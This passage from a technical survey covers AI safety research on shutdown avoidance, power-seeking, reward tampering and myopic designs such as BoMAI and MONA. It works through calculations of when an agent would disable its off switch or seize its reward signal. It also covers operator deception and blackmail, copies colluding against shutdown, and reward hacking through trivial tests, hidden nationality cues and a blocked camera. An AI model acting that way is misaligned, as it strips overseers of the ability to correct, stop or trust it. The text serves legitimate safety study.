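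The dogmatic prior and this proof both use an imagined environment that the agent's past experience can't rule out. The prior uses a hell to stop the agent from exploring, while the proof uses a heaven to force it to explore. A Bayesian agent can give a far-fetched heaven a tiny weight and ignore it, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to check whether it is real. Cohen and colleagues therefore regard AIXI's tendency to stop exploring as reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

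The theorem gives no date for the disaster, and it doesn't apply to an agent guaranteed to do well only in some narrower class of environments. An agent can also count as "incapacitated" without losing any abilities. If the chance of destruction per attempt falls towards 0 because the world is getting safer, destruction stops being accessible under the definition. Cohen and colleagues argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, being unable to destroy itself would normally mean a great loss of capacity, and they give the example of mental hospitals that keep pens from patients.

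The same paper also proposes an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee lets the mentor act with a probability that depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. Otherwise, it maximises value in its Bayesian mixture. If its effective horizon is bounded, Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to 0.

In a 10 × 10 grid where traps gave a reward of −30 at every later step, Mentee earned more than Inq, two other exploring agents and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee, since the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. The theory doesn't guarantee that Mentee will avoid walking into a trap on its own when it wrongly believes that doing so will increase its reward.

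### Planning for the worst credible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that remaining danger. Their agent has a countable list of world-models and another of mentor-models, each of which is a policy that the mentor might be following. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. With all values on the 0-to-1 scale, it goes through these steps each time it acts:

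1. It updates its credences in the world-models by Bayes' rule and keeps the most credible ones, stopping once their combined weight exceeds β.
2. It finds each policy's lowest value in any of the models it kept, and selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest. Call that value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to its credences, and calculates X, the value of that mentor-model's policy in that world-model.
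4. It draws a random positive number Z, for example between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows the policy from step 2.

It updates its credences in the mentor-models only after steps on which the mentor acted.

In the opening example, an ordinary Bayesian agent takes the option if its credence in the trap is below 40%. An agent with β = 0.95 declines if that credence is 5% or more, because the trap is then among the models it keeps. With β = 0.99, it declines at 1% or more. These thresholds are the same at every γ.

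This caution also prevents the agent from exploring where exploring is harmless. If it could return to the familiar reward after one bad step, the worst case of trying the option would still be slightly worse than keeping the familiar reward, so the agent would never try the option on its own, even at a γ above 5/6. It could learn about the option only from the mentor.

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.8 to the option being a trap and is sure that the mentor would take it. Its pessimistic value Y is 0.6. With probability 0.2, it draws the world-model in which the option gives a reward of 1, so X is 1. It then defers to the mentor if Z is below 0.4, which also has probability 0.2, so it defers on 4% of steps. If the mentor takes the option and it gives the reward of 1, the agent rules out the trap and gets a reward of 1 from then on. If the mentor takes the familiar reward instead,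 the agent stops believing that the mentor would take the option and stops asking. If the mentor takes the option and it is a trap, the agent loses all future reward because it asked.

Cohen and Hutter's practical version of the planner runs expectimax up to the effective horizon and takes the minimum over the kept models at every step. The minimum can come from one model at one step and a different model at a later step, so this version is at least as pessimistic as the planner's definition.

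### What pessimism guarantees

The performance guarantee assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are on the agent's lists, and that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some fixed positive amount. If so, then with probability 1, the pessimistic policy's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor tends to 0.

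The proof of this result depends on discounting. Suppose some policy that the agent still considers plausible for the mentor kept a lasting advantage over the agent's own policy. The agent would keep deferring, and would learn what that policy achieves over the next k steps, for any k. The agent's pessimistic values would then reflect any advantage within those steps, and the agent would act on it. Any remaining advantage would have to lie more than k steps away, where it is worth at most γᵏ. Since γᵏ shrinks to 0 as k grows, the lasting advantage must be 0.

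The safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened before. It requires that a program can tell from the history and the current action whether E is occurring, within the limits on time and memory that define the agent's class of world-models. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. Let μ_E be the environment that matches the true one until E occurs and gives a reward of 0 forever after. The chance that the agent, acting without the mentor, is ever the first to cause E is at most:

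(1−β) / (prior weight of μ_E)

Until E happens, μ_E makes the same predictions as the true environment, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The true environment's weight is unlikely to fall far, since the chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore probably stays among the kept models for the agent's whole life. Causing E then has a pessimistic value of 0. Either some other policy has a higher pessimistic value or Y is 0, in which case the mentor decides.

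The environment μ_E is another imagined hell, used here as a safeguard. The dogmatic prior had to make hell almost certain to keep AIXI obedient, but a pessimistic agent avoids any hell in its kept set. The mentor can also lift the prohibition on E by causing E and showing that no disaster follows.

The bound doesn't contain γ. It covers the agent's whole life and applies equally to early and late events, whereas a limit on discounted cost can be met even when failure is certain, if the failure comes late enough. The guarantee can also cover an action that sets off a disaster a thousand steps later, provided a program could identify the action from the history. It doesn't cover dangers that depend on something the history doesn't reveal.

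A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives ½. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses "heads" more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. If β is close enough to 1, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can recognise such actions within the same limits. The mentor must be trustworthy, because the guarantee doesn't cover anything the mentor does.

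### The cost of pessimism

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is practical only with a very simple class of models. Their performance results also hold only in the limit, with no bound on how often the agent defers or how badly it performs in the meantime. They mention 2003 tests by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism, which considered the worst case however unlikely it was, did more harm than good.

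The agent also avoids unprecedented events whether they are good or bad, since it doesn't know which ones its designers fear. It waits for the mentor to act first whether the event would be a new medical treatment or a new kind of accident.

The required β may be very close to 1. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the chance of causing E below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over. If the true environment's weight reaches one half and μ_E takes ten more bits to describe than the true environment does, the agent needs a β of about 0.999995 for the same 1% limit.

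These figures weaken the paper's informal argument that the agent would outperform a human mentor. That argument relies on the claim, made with some hesitation, that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. An agent with β = 0.99 could exploit such patterns, but at that setting the safety bound is below 1 only for events whose μ_E has a prior weight above 1%.

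## Shutdown, power and control of the reward

An agent that earns reward only while it is running has the same reason to avoid being switched off as to avoid any other trap. Suppose it earns 1 per step, and at each step there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its operators switch it off permanently. Its future is worth 1/(1−0.999γ) by the hazard formula while the switch works, and 1/(1−γ) once the switch is disabled. The difference is the most reward it would give up now to disable the switch. The last column covers a different case, in which the agent gives up no reward to try disabling the switch, but the operators switch it off at once if it fails.

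| γ | Value, switch working | Value, switch disabled | Highest price | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 10 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 90.99 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 500.3 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

An agent with γ = 0.999 would refuse a 1% risk of losing all future reward in exchange for an extra reward of 1, but it would accept a 50% chance of immediate shutdown to remove its off switch. Neither choice requires a survival instinct, because the agent values future reward highly and shutdown would end that reward.

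This calculation covers only one reward function, though, and an agent whose rewards were all negative would want the switch to work. How widely agents would share the motive to avoid shutdown depends on what is optimal under other reward functions.

### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied this question in finite Markov decision processes, where the agent knows the environment and each state carries a fixed reward. They define the power of a state s as the best value the agent can get from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

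POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

This example simplifies a graph from the paper. From the start, the agent can go to Off, where it stays forever, or to A. From A it can stay or move to B, and from B it can stay or return to A. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, then for any γ the power of Off is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of A is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

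The share of reward functions for which Off is the best choice depends on γ. On the 0-to-1 scale, Off is worth R(Off), and A is worth the larger of R(A) and (1−γ)R(A) + γR(B). This larger value averages 1/2 + γ/6, so Off is best with probability 1/2 − γ/6. That is almost a half for a very impatient agent, 35% at γ = 0.9 and about a third for a very patient one. Patience matters more when the agent has more to do after staying on. With 99 connected states in place of A and B, the probability that Off is best is 45% at γ = 0.1, 6% at γ = 0.9 and 1.5% at γ = 0.99.

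### What symmetry proves

The theorems apply to any reward function and do not assume uniform rewards. They are based on counting the outcomes when the function's rewards are rearranged among the states, as the table does for rewards of 3, 2 and 0.

| R(Off) | R(A) | R(B) | Best at γ = 0.5 | Best at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Off | Off |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Off | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Stay on | Stay on |
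| 2 | 0 | 3 | Off | Stay on |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | Stay on | Stay on |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | Stay on | Stay on |

Each choice is better in three of the six rows at γ = 0.5, and staying on is better in four of them at γ = 0.9. The fourth row switches to staying on at γ = 2/3, where waiting one step for the reward of 3 becomes worthwhile.

At every γ, at least as many reward functions favour staying on as favour Off. If a reward function favours Off, swapping the rewards of Off and A produces one that favours staying on, because the agent can now stay in A and collect what it would have collected in Off. Each function that favours Off is therefore paired with a different one that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues prove the general version, in which one action's possible futures must include a relabelled copy of the other's.

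They describe this condition as hard to satisfy. The match would fail if the agent had to pass through a corridor before reaching A, because the agent could stay in Off but not in the corridor. The full graph in the paper has such corridors, so the theorem that holds at every γ compares the graph's two rooms with each other but not with shutdown.

For shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider the case γ = 1, where the agent maximises average reward. The states or cycles in which the agent can end up then matter, but the route to them does not. Being shut down is one such state, and it prevents the agent from reaching any of the others, so the best policy avoids it for most arrangements of the rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of different long-run patterns by turning away, but only the "game over" screen by going on. Turning away is therefore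 best for most reward functions, including many that are unrelated to the game's score.

A result at γ = 1 does not automatically hold at γ = 0.999. Suppose that staying on first sends the agent into one of two corridors at random, after which it can settle in A or B. One state has reward 0 and every other state has reward 1. If either corridor has the 0, Off is better at every γ below 1, by at most half a unit of reward. If Off has the 0, staying on is better, and if A or B has it, the two options tie. Off is therefore better in two cases and staying on in one. At γ = 1 the half-unit loss disappears from the average reward, so the two corridor cases become ties and only the case that favors staying on remains.

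Turner and colleagues prove that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding result for optimal actions to future work. They also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

They also prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their power differs by at most 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, a move that can be reversed in one step therefore changes power by at most 0.01, and a patient agent's power depends mostly on irreversible choices. This can make an agent careful as well as hard to stop. In one of the paper's examples, a robot tends to avoid breaking a vase because doing so removes options.

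### Immediate and lasting options

The same definition can rank two positions differently at low and high γ. Suppose a "hub" offers a choice of nine states for one step, all of which then lead to the same dead end. A "gate" leads through a single corridor to a permanent choice among three states. With uniform rewards, the best of nine averages 0.9 and the best of three averages 0.75, which gives:

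- Power of the hub: 0.9(1−γ) + 0.5γ
- Power of the gate: 0.5(1−γ) + 0.75γ

At γ = 0.1, the hub has power 0.86 and the gate has 0.53. At γ = 0.9, the hub has 0.54 and the gate has 0.73. The two have equal power at γ of about 0.62. An impatient agent has the most power where it has many immediate options, while a patient agent has the most power where it can still choose its final position. Lowering γ therefore changes where an agent seeks power, as well as weakening its tendency to seek it.

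An optimal agent also does not always move to the more powerful position. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move gives access to three places where the agent can stay, and a second move gives access to only two of those three. At γ = 1, the first move leads to a position with power 3/4 and the second to one with power 2/3, but the first move is optimal for only a third of reward functions and is a longer route than necessary for the rest.

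### From theorems to forecasts

These results concern optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring power by the policies an agent can actually find. In their example, one position leads easily to two final states. Another leads to three, but two of them require one exact action out of 10^(10^10). With uniformly distributed rewards, an optimal agent gets an average of 2/3 from the first position and 3/4 from the second. A learner that never finds the rare actions gets only 1/2 from the second, so the first position gives it more power.

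Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing some parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. It also shows that the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. This answers the objection that only a perfect maximiser would seek power, but it doesn't establish which parameter settings training produces.

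In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports the fear of catastrophe, and he argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal arguments establish it. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the law.

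In the reward model, a scruple of this kind has to be represented as a loss of reward. If interfering with its switch lost an agent 10 units of reward, the agent would leave the switch alone at γ = 0.99, where disabling it gains 9 units, but the same penalty would not stop it at γ = 0.999, where disabling it gains 500. So Thorstad is right that a motive for power need not outweigh an agent's other motives, but how strong those motives must be depends on the horizon.

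His second objection is to counting states. Suppose the designers replace Off with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states, the only alternatives are A and B, and rewards are drawn uniformly at random, then the best state is in Dreamland with probability 98%, so a very patient agent would usually go there. If the theorems predict behaviour, the designers can therefore easily steer the agent into harmless states. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

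Thorstad also doubts that facts about permuted rewards are relevant to any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the road and abhors robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards. They add that avoiding the bad ones may be hard.

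The Dreamland objection holds against any reply that still counts outcomes the same way, because the count depends on how finely the modeller divides them. The objection does not apply to what the agent loses by removing the switch, because working out that loss involves no counting.

That calculation requires only an agent that maximises a reward which stops at shutdown. It does not show whether training produces such an agent. Thorstad's evidence on that question is that the language model GPT-4o refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly. A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent built on it would act.

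### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. His agent moves through a finite decision tree and maximises the expected utility of the final outcome. Its utility function is random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A position gives more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways:

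| What the stronger position offers | How an agent with random goals chooses |
|---|---|
| All the weaker position's lotteries and some others | More likely to take the stronger position |
| A range that extends beyond the weaker one's in every direction | Almost certain to take it |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker position's lotteries and some others | At least as likely to take it |
| A range that extends beyond such a copy in every direction | More likely to take it |

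Survival usually meets the first test, because a surviving agent could do nothing, with roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Free information meets a weak form of that test, since the agent can always ignore what it learns.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will prefer. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes three outcomes and dislikes one gets an outcome it likes with probability 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. For an agent that likes only one outcome, the probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2. Which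 position is more attractive therefore depends on the agent's goals.

The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in the model would want that power, unless its prospects were already very good or seeking it required giving up too much. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI that could dominate the world than that of one among many rivals. He does not claim that aligning such systems is hard, or that real ones will have anything like random goals.

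His model has no discount factor, and its assumption of ignorance about the agent's utilities fits patient agents best. An agent with γ = 0.9 is almost indifferent between outcomes that differ only after a hundred steps. Anyone who knows this already knows something about the agent's utilities, and can predict that it will give up little to gain power it could use only later.

### Taking control of the reward

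A more specific argument starts from how an agent learns what its reward depends on. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent planning in an unknown environment will have reason to seize control of the process that delivers its reward. The steps below show where a long horizon matters.

1. The data about the goal are ambiguous. If people send a large reward when they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that their satisfaction is what counts, or that the sending of the reward is. Both hypotheses fit every observation as long as the two go together. No horizon is needed here, but the agent must not start with a strong bias against the second hypothesis.

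2. The agent finds it worthwhile to test the second hypothesis. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step from honest work and gives a 20% chance to the idea that altering the signal would yield 1 per step. If it can try this for one step and then go back, the test is the untried option of the earlier example, and it is worthwhile only if γ is above 5/6. If a failed test means permanent shutdown, the agent needs a credence above 60%, whatever its γ.

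3. Some available course of action gives it control. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, notes that this fails for a system with a narrow set of actions, but that internet access could open up many complex ones. Long preparations require patience. If the agent must forgo reward for 50 steps and then has a 90% chance of earning 1 per step forever, it prefers this to honest work only if γ is above 0.992. If preparation takes one step, any γ above 2/3 is enough.

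4. The agent defeats people who try to stop it. The premise is that an advanced agent will probably beat a weaker player in any game it is possible to win. This concerns ability, though a contest that lasts longer than the agent's horizon offers it little to win.

5. The agent goes on protecting its control. Once its reward is at the maximum, it can improve its prospects only by making interruption less likely. If protection costs reward, the horizon matters again: removing a one-in-a-million hazard per step is worth 0.01 at γ = 0.99, about 1 at γ = 0.999 and 99 at γ = 0.9999. If protection costs the agent no reward, even an impatient one has a reason to add more.

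According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers conclude that, under their assumptions, such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

Each premise is plausible for some agents, but the conclusion requires all of them to hold at once. The second step would fail if the agent were biased against the signal hypothesis or if testing it meant giving up too much reward. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward process, which allows for designs that lack one. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* raises a more basic doubt about whether trained models aim at reward at all. Training uses reward to adjust a network,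 and the network may come to pursue something else that was correlated with reward during training. The argument about the signal would then not apply to it directly, although its other goal might still give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

### The agent as part of its world

AIXI stands outside its environment, so it has no concept of the hardware that runs it. One could argue that it therefore has no reason to avoid being unplugged.

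AIXI can still resist being unplugged without understanding what unplugging does to it. Some of the programs in its mixture give a reward of 0 forever, or stop producing percepts, after certain histories. Martin and colleagues proved that these two outcomes have the same value. If those programs have enough weight and the histories include someone reaching for the plug, the expectimax calculation favors actions that avoid those histories.

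The difficulty is how those programs would gain weight. An agent can learn from damage it survives. If overheating slows its motors and reduces its reward, it learns to stay cool. It can also see that other machines stop working when people unplug them, but nothing in its model identifies the agent itself as the same kind of machine.

An agent that has been shut down and restarted several times may underestimate the risk that the next shutdown will be final. The agent counts time in percepts, so if someone unplugs it for a week and restarts it, the next percept directly follows the last and it misses no reward. Suppose it starts out considering two hypotheses equally likely, that unplugging is always harmless and that each unplugging has an even chance of being final. After ten safe restarts, its credence in the second has fallen to about 0.1%. At γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, it would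 then give up only about 0.05 in reward to avoid the next unplugging, whereas an agent certain of the second hypothesis would give up about 50.

Such an agent would be easy to switch off, but it would also be careless with its own hardware. Designers could hardly rely on its indifference, because one convincing reason to expect a permanent shutdown would make the agent treat shutdown as a large loss again.

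The model has a deeper error that experience can't remove. The expectimax formula takes a maximum at every future choice node, so the planner assumes it will still be able to pick the best action there. Suppose a blow to the processor would leave the robot choosing at random between rewards of 1 and 0. The planner expects 1 per step after the blow, when the average would be 0.5, so at γ = 0.99 it overestimates its discounted future reward by about 50. It could still get the value right with a hypothesis that the world scrambles its actions after a blow. But that hypothesis wrongly places the fault outside the processor, so the planner couldn't use it to predict what else a damaged processor might do.

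*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* changes this part of the model by giving agents beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent's own policy as well as its surroundings. The agents predict their own actions along with their percepts, so they can in principle treat a fault in their own decision-making as a possible event. The simplest version picks the action with the highest predicted value, given how it expects to behave afterwards, and does no tree search.

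An agent that predicts its own behavior can also treat its choice as evidence. If it knows that a copy of itself faces the same decision, it can infer that the copy will probably do what it does. The paper shows how two such agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

The same reasoning can help agents avoid shutdown together. Suppose two copies can disable their shared switch only if both act, and trying reduces each one's reward by 5. At γ = 0.99, success is worth 9 to each. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent and gives it an even chance of acting expects to gain only 4.5, less than the 5 it would lose, so it does nothing, but an agent that is certain its copy will make the same choice expects 9 and acts. At γ = 0.9, success is worth only 0.09, so neither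 kind of agent acts.

The new model makes the problem of dogmatic priors worse. AIXI with a dogmatic prior obeys a fixed policy because it believes that disobedience leads to permanent zero reward. An embedded agent can believe that deviating from its policy is itself strong evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward, so it never deviates and never learns whether the belief is true. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy and any environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response.

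These agents are also impossible to compute, and the guarantee that they predict one another consistently holds only if they all share the same idealised source of predictions. The paper leaves open how an embedded agent could safely change its own decision procedure or goals while staying aligned with its earlier version. An agent that can represent itself as part of the world can also represent its discount factor as something that someone might change, and a patient agent has reason to object to a change that would shorten its horizon.

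## Shortening the horizon as a safety measure

The argument for a short horizon is that disabling an off switch, gathering resources or seizing the reward signal usually reduces reward at first and increases it only later. A myopic agent, one that gives no weight to reward beyond a short period, gains nothing from the later increase. Designers who want such an agent would have to build in the short horizon from the start, before the agent has a reason to object.

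### A low discount factor and a hard cut-off

A low γ reduces the weight of later reward without eliminating it. Suppose a scheme costs 1 unit of reward now and pays a single sum 100 steps later. At γ = 0.9, that sum has a weight of about 0.000027, so the agent goes ahead if the sum is more than about 38,000. At γ = 0.99, a sum of 2.8 is enough. An agent with a hard cut-off after 50 steps refuses the scheme, however large the sum.

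Capping the reward narrows the gap between the two designs. If no reward is above 1 per step, everything from step 100 onwards is worth at most 0.00027 to the agent with γ = 0.9, so it will never give up more than that in earlier discounted reward to secure it. The designs then differ mainly over schemes that require no sacrifice of earlier reward. The agent with the low γ still prefers such a scheme because it counts even a tiny gain. The agent with the cut-off is indifferent, but it may still carry out the scheme, depending on how it breaks ties.

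A cut-off also interferes less with ordinary work than a lower discount factor does. A γ of about 0.955 reduces the weight of a reward 100 steps away to 1%, but it also reduces the weight of a reward 20 steps away to 40%. A cut-off at 100 steps leaves the nearer reward at full weight.

The cut-off can move forward with the agent or fall at fixed times that divide the agent's life into episodes. If it moves, every action can still affect rewards the agent values. Nothing that happens after a fixed episode ends can affect the reward the agent was maximising during it. A designer can use this by preventing the agent from influencing the outside world until the episode ends.

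### An episodic agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose an agent built this way, which they call Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It works as follows:

1. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
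2. At the start of each episode, BoMAI selects the single most credible world-model. It then follows the policy with the highest expected total reward for that episode alone.
3. If someone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any steps left in it give a reward of 0.
4. Once the operator leaves, BoMAI's output can influence the outside world, but BoMAI has already received all its reward for the episode.
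5. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. This is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from it.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and BoMAI earns 1 unit of reward per step. If it persuaded the operator to open the door after step 60, it would lose the remaining 40 units, and any power it gained outside would bring it no reward in that episode. An agent that valued its whole future might well give up those 40 units to control all its later rewards. BoMAI gives later episodes no weight, so it has no reason to give up any reward in the current one.

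Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's reward per episode is eventually at least as high as the mentor's would be, and that the probability of BoMAI handing an episode to the mentor falls to 0. For the proof, they assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among BoMAI's candidates. They also speculate that BoMAI would do far better than any human, because it would learn more from the same observations.

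### Which world-models count as simple

The sealed room makes schemes to influence the outside world useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI plans with a learned model that might not reflect this. Until someone tampers with the computer's memory, BoMAI's observations fit the hypothesis that its reward is the number the operator types and the hypothesis that its reward is the number stored in memory equally well. If BoMAI plans using the second hypothesis, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number.

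Cohen and colleagues address this with a prior that favours models in which the outside world is frozen during an episode. Each world-model is a program that can use only ℓ memory cells during an episode but unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, ten extra cells divide the weight by ten billion. A model in which only the room affects the episode's reward can leave all its calculations about the outside world until the episode is over. If outside events affect that reward, the model has to make those calculations during the episode, which should take more memory.

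The safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model in which BoMAI can raise an episode's reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using such models permanently approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

As evidence for the assumption, the researchers looked at agents with above-median scores on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning tasks. Agents for larger environments used more memory. This supports the general idea that modeling larger systems takes more memory, but it is weak evidence about models of a room, an operator and the world outside.

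A very small β can also slow learning, because the memory penalty applies to the true model too. At β = 0.1, a cruder model that needs 100 fewer cells starts with 10¹⁰⁰ times as much weight, and BoMAI may need a great deal of evidence before the true model outweighs it. The theorems don't reflect this delay because they describe only the long run.

For the period before that, the researchers argue informally that BoMAI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still makes only informal claims about this period.

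The researchers also discuss what could go wrong between BoMAI and its operator:

- **Deception:** BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. The researchers do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer and improve the procedure, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against a proposal. This reply is too optimistic if people act on a faulty answer before discovering the fault.
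- **Blackmail:** BoMAI could threaten damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. The researchers reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works only if the operator recognises which actions would carry out the threat.

Like AIXI, BoMAI is impossible to run in practice. The researchers hope that designers can apply the same principles once practical general agents exist.

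### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply a short horizon to the training of neural networks in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two coordinated steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if high reward follows later, so it can teach an agent to set up a trick at one step and profit from it at a later one. MONA strengthens an action only for the reward given at that step, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer judges how much each action improves the agent's future prospects and adds this judgement, called approval, to the immediate reward.

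In the original safe-or-gamble problem, an agent with γ = 0 always plays safe, because safe gives 0.5 now and gambling gives 0. Suppose an overseer with γ = 0.9 adds an approval reward to each action, equal to the discounted value of what can follow it. That value is 6.08 for safe, since the agent can still gamble later, and 6.75 for gambling. The agent still doesn't look ahead, but it now gambles, as a far-sighted agent would, because safe totals 0.5 + 6.08 = 6.58 and gambling totals 6.75.

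Farquhar and colleagues prove that this works in general. If approval equals the value of what follows under the optimal policy, the myopic agent's policy is optimal too. If it equals the value of what follows under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The overseer is supposed to predict this value without observing what the action leads to. The agent may still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the present action, but it has no reason to set up a trick for a later step.

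### Results in three test environments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write code that passes them | Learned to write trivial tests and code that passed without solving the problem | Learned to write more varied tests and better code |
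| Summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary | Learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | Did not use nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Learned to block the camera and push in two boxes | Learned to push in one box |

The first two tasks used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one coding problem, the program had to sort a list. The model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA used Python's sorting function. Over ten training runs of each method, the models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate tests they had not written.

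In the loan task, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA averaged about 0.4, and the model with ordinary training averaged more. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the second model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

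The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 4 × 4 grid and lasts up to 50 steps. An episode normally ends when the camera sees a box enter the hole. Each box earns a reward of 1 and each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so blocking the camera slightly lowers the total reward at first and raises it only when the second box goes in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined data the original researchers had released for neural networks trained on this task. Ordinary training produced reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA produced no reward hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

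The researchers also varied the number of steps over which the agent optimised. With accurate approval, a one-step agent behaved as intended, and reward hacking appeared as the horizon grew. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but some horizons gave good performance without reward hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe. But designers of a real system would not know in advance how many steps the shortest harmful trick takes.

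Another experiment started with a network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA stopped this behavior, which shows that the method can remove reward hacking as well as prevent an agent from discovering it.

The evidence for longer tasks is limited, since each language-model task had only two steps and the longer task was set in a small grid. In the coding task, the researchers instructed the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it. A fourth environment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent.

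### The cost in performance

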